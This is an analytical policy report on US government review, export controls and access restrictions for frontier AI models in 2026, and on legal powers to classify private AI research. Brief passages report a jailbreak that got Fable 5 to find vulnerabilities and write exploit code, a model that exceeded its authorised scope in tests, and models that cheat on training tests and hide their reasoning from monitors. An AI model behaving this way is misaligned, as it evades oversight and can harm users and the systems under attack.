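Accounts differ on how much control the government had over GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report from The Information cited in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI publicly said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Approving each customer would be stricter than many licensing schemes, but the government would not be licensing access if it only received a list of customers.

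Conner worries more about favouritism. He argues that without public rules, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's go ahead. He presents these cases as hypothetical, but they are a fair objection to the design because nothing the administration has published would reveal such a decision or give the losing side grounds to appeal.

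Supporters of light regulation have made similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (quoted by Nolan). Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned in the center's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a review backed by classified benchmarks is "exactly the sort of thing that can grow teeth later". He also questioned the need for review, arguing that models get better at finding software flaws gradually and that each new release adds little risk. His argument is a reason not to review every minor update, but many small improvements can still add up to a dangerous model, and a threshold is one way to detect this.

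*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also describes the order as groundwork for a mandatory regime, but presents this as a strength. A mandatory regime would need some way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the order creates one. Whether people see this benchmark as a threat or an achievement depends largely on whether they want licensing to follow.

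Tillipman's forecast about purchasing preferences and the remark about "good graces" suggest how a company that wants federal work could come to find a voluntary scheme hard to refuse. The June restrictions are stronger evidence for the critics' case.

### The case for a voluntary and partly secret review

The administration's defenders cite the disclaimer and existing practice. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called model sharing under the order "purely voluntary". Because five major developers already had agreements with CAISI, Mehta and Williams saw the order as extending an industry practice to more agencies and doubted that it would change much. They meant this only partly as praise, since they thought the public wanted stronger regulation. They wrote soon after the signing and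 did not address the export controls of 12 June, which are the critics' best evidence.

Keeping the tests secret is technically justified because a test loses its value once a model has learned the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the wider skill. A developer that knew the NSA's exact tasks could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

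This is a good reason to hide the tasks, and perhaps the threshold, but not to hide who carries out the review, how the administration selects partners or what a developer can do if it disagrees. Examination boards, for example, keep their questions secret until the exam but publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals.

The strongest argument for the review itself is that it warns defenders first, giving them time to make repairs before attackers can use the same tool. The Congressional Research Service thought a review window might help detect vulnerabilities and possible abuse earlier. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that pre-release security review is "reasonable in principle" but criticizes the secrecy and the White House's discretion.

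The value of a head start depends on who gets it. A large bank can assign a team to search its software within days, but a rural hospital may have nobody to do so, and the order does not specify how such organisations would use what they receive. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* advises that partners may also have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government. Federal systems that hold details of many models and unrepaired flaws also become an attractive target for attackers.

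### What happens to a developer that declines

No public report describes a developer refusing the review, which would be the clearest test of whether it is voluntary. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, Forlini reported. OpenAI put Astra, its first model with a "critical" level of cyber capability, through the new review. Altman acknowledged that the process was not mandatory and added, "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Developers would all be likely to participate if the review was useful and took little effort, but also if they were afraid to refuse, so the cases closest to a refusal are more informative.

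Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to government review of their models before release. They had released models for years without such review, and there is no sign that any agency punished them. xAI even won a Defense Department contract in that period. CAISI's testing was therefore voluntary in practice as well as in law, at least until Mythos made officials more anxious about what models could do.

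Anthropic's experience in June is harder to interpret. Conner treats the export controls as a punishment that warned other developers to comply, but he identifies no review that Anthropic had refused, so the case does not establish that the government punishes developers for declining review. Anthropic had been under a testing agreement since 2024 and its models were still unavailable for 19 days, which shows that taking part does not guarantee that a developer can keep its models on sale.

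The release of GPT-5.6 is the closest case to licensing in practice. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but the government asked for a limited one, and OpenAI complied and waited. The request came two weeks after the government had forced a rival's models off the market, so it implied a threat whether or not officials intended one. But it also came five weeks before agencies finished the framework, and the order gave them no power to enforce it.

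The critics are right about the government's leverage, but the evidence does not show that it comes from Executive Order 14409. It comes mainly from export control law, which the disclaimer does not affect. Developers are freer than they would be under a licensing law in that they may release a model unless officials step in, but they are less secure because they lack the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that such a law would normally provide. The defenders' account would look much stronger if a developer released a covered model without review and kept both its customers and its government contracts, but none is publicly known to have tried.

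## The restricted releases of 2026

The Commerce Department's export control order took Anthropic's newest models off the market in June 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers restricted several other models that year, sometimes before any official is known to have asked and sometimes with no known government involvement. Useful points of comparison are who decided, what reason they gave, who kept access, how long the restriction lasted, and whether the government took part as a customer or as an authority.

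### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. No major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI held back GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic made the decision itself, citing cybersecurity. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but the company argued that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Its system card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it had not put on the market, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

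Selected organisations could use the model through a programme that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes as a head start for defenders. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), but promised participants up to $100 million in free use. That is about 50 times what the Department of Defense initially committed under its 2025 agreement with the company, so income from the state is very unlikely to have been the motive.

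Government agencies were nevertheless among the users. In April Axios reported that the NSA had access, although the Department of Defense, to which it belongs, had blacklisted Anthropic. Britain's equivalent agency had access through the UK AI Security Institute. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but the agency may have been searching its own systems for weaknesses, as most other participants were. DiMolfetta reported that a US official told The Economist's defence editor that NSA red teams, authorised staff who attack a network to find its weaknesses, had tested internal networks with Mythos. Senator Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all classified systems, but the official said he had misunderstood the NSA's director. Both accounts are second-hand, but they are easier to reconcile if the testers started with authorised access.

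By late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had access to Mythos, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use. An administration official confirmed the opposition, according to The Edge Singapore, but the computing argument comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. David Sacks was among the officials who believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that capacity was a problem, saying "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted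 in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

If the Journal's sources were right, officials tried to keep a model from other users partly so that the government could have more of it. No other public evidence comes as close to showing that government demand led to a model being withheld from others. However, those who would have lost out were other companies, since the public already had no access. The objection also had little lasting effect. By June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic had expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

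Anthropic never planned to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale. In a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, it said its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". It took a large step towards that goal on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had the Preview.

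### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that he had given no details of the danger.

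The order took effect immediately and covered companies incorporated abroad and everyone who was neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could legally go on using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. The company described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and neither an email address nor a payment card shows someone's citizenship. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, such as a French student in Boston. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

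Some NSA analysts also learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, DiMolfetta reported, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under previous arrangements. The order cut off the government's own analysts, which suggests that officials did not intend it to reserve the model for the state.

Accounts of what prompted the order agree on only a few facts. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Sacks said that the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

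Anthropic thought the findings were minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the tests because the other models were publicly available. The government published no tests of its own.

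Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the department's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", a reference to a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic claims that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the department's testers gave the order less support than Kessler implied. Kessler also acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review export licence applications, had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

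### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identified the June order as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

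Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions that the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports for military intelligence purposes to users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country, and he did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

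Under the "deemed export" rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so an engineer who gives a foreign colleague the source code of a controlled program may need a licence. It is less clear that Anthropic releases any technology when someone asks Fable a question, because the user receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

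Congress also seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein pointed out that the House thought the bill was necessary because the controls had not traditionally applied to software used this way.

The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model. Anthropic has itself accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this, so it could hardly deny that users can extract a model's abilities by questioning it. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can laboriously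 reconstruct human-readable source code from it. The comparison works well for an ordinary customer, but less well for an organisation that sends millions of questions to copy the model.

Alternatively, the government could treat certain answers as the export. If Fable explained how to build a hacking tool that already needed an export licence, the explanation might count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein found this arguable, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were failing to stop such answers, which was in dispute. The weights fit export law best. Controlling only the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, but it would have barred Anthropic's foreign staff from accessing them, possibly including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

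Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reported. (An API is an interface for programmers.) Anthropic complied anyway. A company that faces criminal penalties has little reason to rely on a favourable reading, so such a letter can keep a model off the market even if a court would later reject it. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that the models are informational materials. A week later the department lifted the controls, which made a ruling much less urgent.

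### How Fable and Mythos came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex to his letter listed the institutions. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but anyone not on the list still needed a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms again.

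The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 18 to 19 days without public access. Full access to Mythos 5 took longer. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Semafor had reported American concern that some partners were too close to China. A foreign company that had used Mythos 5 to check its own systems could therefore buy Fable 5 again before it regained access to Mythos 5.

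Fable 5 came back slightly more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming. When Fable refuses a request, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it.

The government got a lot in return. Lutnick had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards for those models. It also promised technical staff to work with government testers and a "significant" amount of computing capacity for government testing and research. A customer would expect to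 pay for such help. Anthropic presented these commitments as an expansion of earlier cooperation, but it made them just as it was getting its main product back. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks had been spent ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI began what it called a limited preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown officials the models and its launch plans in advance, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It opened the models to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July.

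OpenAI also gave a safety reason for releasing Sol in phases. It said that Sol was a large step up in capability and that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. But it attributed the limited preview to the government's request and argued that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders. It called the preview the strongest path to wider availability and a short-term step while the administration worked out how future reviews would operate.

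Sol was good at finding software flaws. OpenAI reported that on one test of exploiting software, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many output tokens. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not put together a complete one unaided. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell below the "critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. The preview restrictions also covered two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, though Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which customers could already buy. Both had improved at cyber tasks, which gave some reason for caution, but a danger found only in Sol, the strongest model, would not have required delaying all three.

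Who chose the people with access mattered more than how many there were. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only customers approved by the administration could use Sol, though OpenAI did not say this much in its own announcement. The Next Web (2026) described the release as the first time an American AI company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

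Three weeks later, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. His answer shows that the official in charge of export controls saw the Anthropic order as a warning to others. It does not prove that anyone threatened OpenAI, because he was speaking after GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale.

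### GPT-6 Astra

Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out that its next major model, the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical level for cyber capability, and that it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Axios reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

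Two days later OpenAI began supplying Astra to a limited set of organisations. In its launch announcement it promised access within days to paying ChatGPT users and to programmers. The general model was therefore delayed by days, but most users still lack its strongest cyber functions because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI intends to make less restrictive versions available to more defenders through Daybreak.

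Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's own measure, but the public waited longer for GPT-5.6 after its launch. This may be partly because Astra went through government review before its launch. Twenty-seven days passed between OpenAI's August warning and the first deliveries, and the public dates do not show how that time was split between government testing and OpenAI's own preparations. As reviews become routine, more of the waiting will happen before a developer announces anything, so launches will look faster even if customers get the models no sooner.

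OpenAI reserved the cyber functions under its own framework, which predated the executive order. The government's known role was that of an authority testing the model. No public evidence connects the reserved functions to a government contract.

### Models that never went on sale

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today and 9to5Google. The restriction could reflect fear of misuse, a shortage of chips or an official request. Whatever the reason, it is evidence that the practice had spread beyond Anthropic and OpenAI by autumn.

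OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. The government had no known part in OpenAI's decision to shelve it.

OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra matters for government access because it concerns the model's behaviour more than its users' intentions. A developer worried that criminals will use a model to break into hospitals can safely give it to a hospital's security team or to the NSA. If the model itself exceeds its instructions, a security clearance for the user does not solve the problem, and a classified network may be one of the worst places to install it. If OpenAI had withheld the model to serve the state, an agency would probably have received it, but there is no public sign that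 any did.

OpenAI has also withheld a model that does advanced mathematics, The Next Web reported, though in October it published 722 manuscripts that the model had produced. Mathematicians can check the proofs, some of which came with versions that a computer can verify, but they cannot give the model new problems. Here too, the state has no known role.

Later that autumn, more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios about unreleased models that many employees considered too powerful to release safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The employees worried mainly that models learn to cheat on the tests used to train them and increasingly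 conceal their reasoning from the people who monitor them.

Some insiders were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports another idea, which was to offer advanced models only through limited business, scientific and mathematical applications. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, but that the company may hold back releases even when this is costly. These accounts of the debate are anonymous, so they are weak evidence of what either company will do. But they describe how frontier models could become permanently private regardless of government demand.

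### Danger, capacity, publicity or pressure

Fear of misuse explains the design of the restrictions better than any alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI blocked hacking functions for the public and left most others open. They gave defenders access to the blocked functions, and Anthropic widened access to the general model once it had better filters. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on those safeguards. It also set the filters so strictly that they blocked many harmless requests, which annoyed the customers it was trying to win.

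The shortage of computing capacity is a more serious rival explanation than Anthropic's denial suggests. Mythos Preview's input price was five times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which weakly suggests that it was expensive to run. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was considering new funding partly to secure enough infrastructure to run Mythos at scale. Anthropic also evidently limited how much people used Fable 5. When the model returned in July, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after 7 July they had to use paid credits.

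But a company that is short of chips can raise its prices or cap each customer's use, as Anthropic did with Fable. The shortage gives it no reason to send questions about hacking in particular to an older model, which also needs chips. A chip shortage may have made a small first release easier to accept, and the administration used it as an argument, but it does not explain the lasting gap between Fable and Mythos.

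Sceptics see the withholding as advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathised with those who regard Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering for marketing, noting that the company released a version of its supposedly dangerous model two months later. AInauten's *'Too powerful for the public'* summarises an article in which others called the April announcement hype to attract investment. The announcement brought Anthropic a great deal of attention, including a meeting between the treasury secretary and the heads of major banks.

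The quick release is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because Fable blocked the functions that Anthropic had called dangerous in April. If the restriction had been a publicity stunt, Anthropic would also have had little reason to continue it once the publicity was over. Yet when the company released Fable 5.1 in September, it still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Attention was probably a welcome by-product of the decision, and it may have affected how dramatically Anthropic described the model. It also had a drawback, as O'Brien reported that Sacks later cited Amodei's April warnings when he blamed the company for the government's scrutiny.

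State pressure best explains the June shutdown and, despite OpenAI's added safety reason, the GPT-5.6 preview. In each case a government order or request came first, and the company objected to the process. State pressure does not explain the April decision, which Anthropic made before any known government request, or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. In both June cases officials used their authority, and government purchasing played no visible part. In April, however, the officials who objected over computing capacity were also protecting their own use.

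### Weeks for the model, months for the capability

The public got GPT-5.6 after 13 days, and got Fable 5 back in under three weeks. It waited only nine weeks for a model that was as strong as Mythos Preview but had the dangerous functions blocked. These delays can use up much of a developer's time in the lead, and they give selected organisations a head start, but most customers end up with nearly the same model for nearly all their work.

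The restriction on the strongest cyber functions has lasted much longer. Anthropic first withheld them on 7 April and was still limiting them almost five months later, when it launched Mythos 5.1. The public version had gone through two releases by then. An office worker would hardly notice the restriction, but an independent security researcher without an invitation might find that the public model refuses the task it is most useful for.

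That capability may still reach the public by other routes. Less capable models keep improving, and open-weight developers may publish a model with similar skills, as others replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it. GPT-6.1 Astra and the mathematics model differ in that the whole model is withheld, but even there, a few months without a release do not establish that the removal is permanent.

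### The restrictions that nobody announced

All these cases became public because a company announced them or someone told a journalist, so they are not a fair sample of the models that developers withheld in 2026. They would not include a strong model that a company used internally and never mentioned, or a government request that a developer quietly accepted before launch. "Is informed" letters are confidential by design, and the June letter became public only because it forced Anthropic to shut down a product that people were already using. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters to individual companies were increasingly replacing public rules.

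The known cases probably overrepresent short restrictions. A developer has more reason to announce a model that it expects to sell soon, and a delay that ends in a release has a clear length. The three completed waits (63 days for a Mythos-class model, about 18 and a half for Fable 5, and 13 for GPT-5.6) average about 32 days. As a hypothetical example, if developers had also secretly withheld three models for a year each, the average for all six would be about 200 days, so the average of the known cases can be a poor guide to the whole. Leaving out restrictions that have not yet ended, such as those on Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Astra, also makes the average too low.

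Counting every private model as withheld would overstate withholding. Developers test every model for some time before selling it, and they abandon some because they are too expensive or not good enough. Without the Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra, an outsider who heard of an unreleased OpenAI model could not have told whether the company was withholding it or still working on it. Measuring withholding properly would require knowing when each model was ready for sale, and developers do not publish that.

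The table covers the named cases. Where a restriction had no known end, it gives the position at the last public report.

| Model | Who decided | Stated ground | Who kept access | How long | The state's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hacking risk | About 50 organisations, later about 150 | 63 days until the public got Fable 5; the Preview itself never went on general sale | Customer (NSA, reportedly); objected to wider access |
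| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | National security, no details given | Nobody outside Anthropic | 18–19 days | Authority |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then Commerce Department | Hacking risk, then national security | At first nobody outside Anthropic; from 26 June, over 100 US institutions | 14 days for those institutions, longer for others | Authority and customer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI, at the government's request | The government's request; uncertainty about misuse | A small group of partners | 13 days | Authority |
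| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Critical cyber capability | A few testers, for the full cyber functions | Days for the model; no known end for those functions | Reviewer |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Not established | Selected users | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Exceeded its authorised scope in tests | No known outside customer | No known release | None known |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI | Not established | No known outside customer | No known release | None known |

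## When the state can make private research secret

The export control order of June 2026 stopped people from using two of Anthropic's models, but it did not classify any information about them. The US government needs a different kind of power to stop a company from publishing its discoveries, and it has that power only in certain circumstances. A presidential order on classification and two statutes allow it to impose secrecy directly. A third statute, the Defense Production Act, allows it to compel work that it may then be able to classify. The extent of these powers became a practical question in late 2026, when AI companies found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use and the NSA reportedly asked two of them to pause their research.

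### Four legal routes

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most official secrets. An official may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons systems, cryptology or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Those subjects cover much of what a frontier model can do in cyber operations, so it is mainly the ownership and control requirement that protects private research from classification. The order defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to the information. An agency does not gain that authority merely by wanting a company to keep its research secret.

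The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventors who have no connection with the government, but only once they apply for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys faces up to two years in prison. Each order lasts a year in peacetime, but the office can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. An AI developer can avoid the act by keeping its weights and training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. Someone who finds a new way to attack a cipher may have no reason to apply either, since US law does not allow patents on mathematics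 alone.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information can be secret without any official having seen it. The act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Lawyers call such data "born secret". The government can ask a court to stop its disclosure, and can prosecute people who disclose it intending to harm the country. If a chatbot worked out part of a weapon design from public physics, it could arguably create Restricted Data on a company's servers. That possibility gives developers a legal reason, as well as a safety reason, to filter such conversations. The act does not cover encryption, or AI in general. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the act as a precedent for letting agencies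 classify AI research done outside government, but conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law first.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to perform them before other work. It also lets the government demand information about industrial capacity. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The act contains no general power to forbid publication. The Commerce Department's rules under the act let a supplier refuse an order in some cases, such as when the buyer rejects the supplier's regular terms of sale, or when the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in two years. A privately held model might qualify for the second exception, although the Commerce Department can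 direct otherwise. Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic concerned the Pentagon's access to Claude, and carrying it out would not in itself have made anything secret.

### What a contract changes

President Carter's 1978 classification order barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless the research revealed classified information that the researcher had received. The current order has no such explicit rule, but its condition about ownership and control has much the same effect.

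A government contract can meet that condition immediately, because the contractor produces the work for the government. The contract normally comes with a specification of what is classified. If the contractor unexpectedly creates something else it believes should be secret, it must protect the information and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A company that makes the same discovery without a contract has no such duty. Work under a contract compelled by the Defense Production Act is also work for the government, so it can meet the condition too.

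Employees can also bind themselves to secrecy by signing agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. The Court let the government take the profits from his book even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information. Lab employees who sign nondisclosure agreements to get a security clearance likewise accept limits that the government could not easily impose on people who had not signed.

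Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model for two customers. For a bank, it uses 50,000 reports of suspicious payments to make the model better at spotting money laundering. For an intelligence agency, it uses 50,000 secret reports on how a foreign government pays its agents through front companies. Both versions end up good at tracing hidden payments. Real adaptations are often more modest. Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* describes improved handling of foreign languages, for example.

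| Legal route | The bank's version | The agency's version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Does not apply, since the data, money and staff are all private | Applies; the weights are probably secret because they may reproduce the reports |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Applies only if someone seeks a patent | Same, but the agency hardly needs it |
| Atomic Energy Act | Applies only to nuclear data | Same |
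| Defense Production Act | The bank may have to wait while the developer fills government orders | The agency could be the customer with priority |

The original model remains unclassified, so the developer can keep selling it. The status of a new training technique is less clear. If the developer's engineers discover a technique that halves the number of false alarms while they are working for the agency, and the contract covers such results, the agency may be able to classify it. The developer could then not publish the technique or use it in the bank's version. If the same engineers had discovered it a month earlier while working for the bank, the classification order would not have applied. A developer therefore has a reason to do general research with its own money and staff before it offers the results to an agency.

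The agency might also learn that the bank's version can expose payments made to American spies. That could make the bank's version more dangerous than the agency's own, but the order would still not apply to it. Officials could ask the developer to withhold the model or try to persuade a court to intervene. They could also offer the developer a contract for further work, and the government could then classify anything produced under it.

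### The encryption warnings of 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in any useful time. In their joint statement of 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US cyber offices said that the AI companies' discoveries about some encryption in use did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). In a separate statement the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to an Associated Press report on WPXI's site.

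The two statements are compatible because the NSA was also thinking about later years. It warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages until they could decrypt them. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is that if data must stay secret for *x* years and replacing the encryption takes *y* years, the old encryption has to hold for *x + y* years. An agency that needs four years to replace its systems, and whose messages must stay secret for ten, depends on the old encryption for 14 years. An attack that becomes practical in year nine is not an immediate threat, but it would still expose some of those messages. The joint statement also does not rule out an immediate danger to a few systems.

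Neither statement named the companies or the weakened systems, but the NSA's guidance to operators of sensitive government networks offers some hints. The agency told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not claim that anyone had broken them. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. In Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report, experts pointed to 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used alternative to RSA, as a likely concern, though this remains an informed guess.

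On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request, and attributes the claim to a single outlet. Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, writes that the Financial Times reported the same request. The second report makes the claim more credible, though both newspapers relied on unnamed sources and may have spoken to the same ones.

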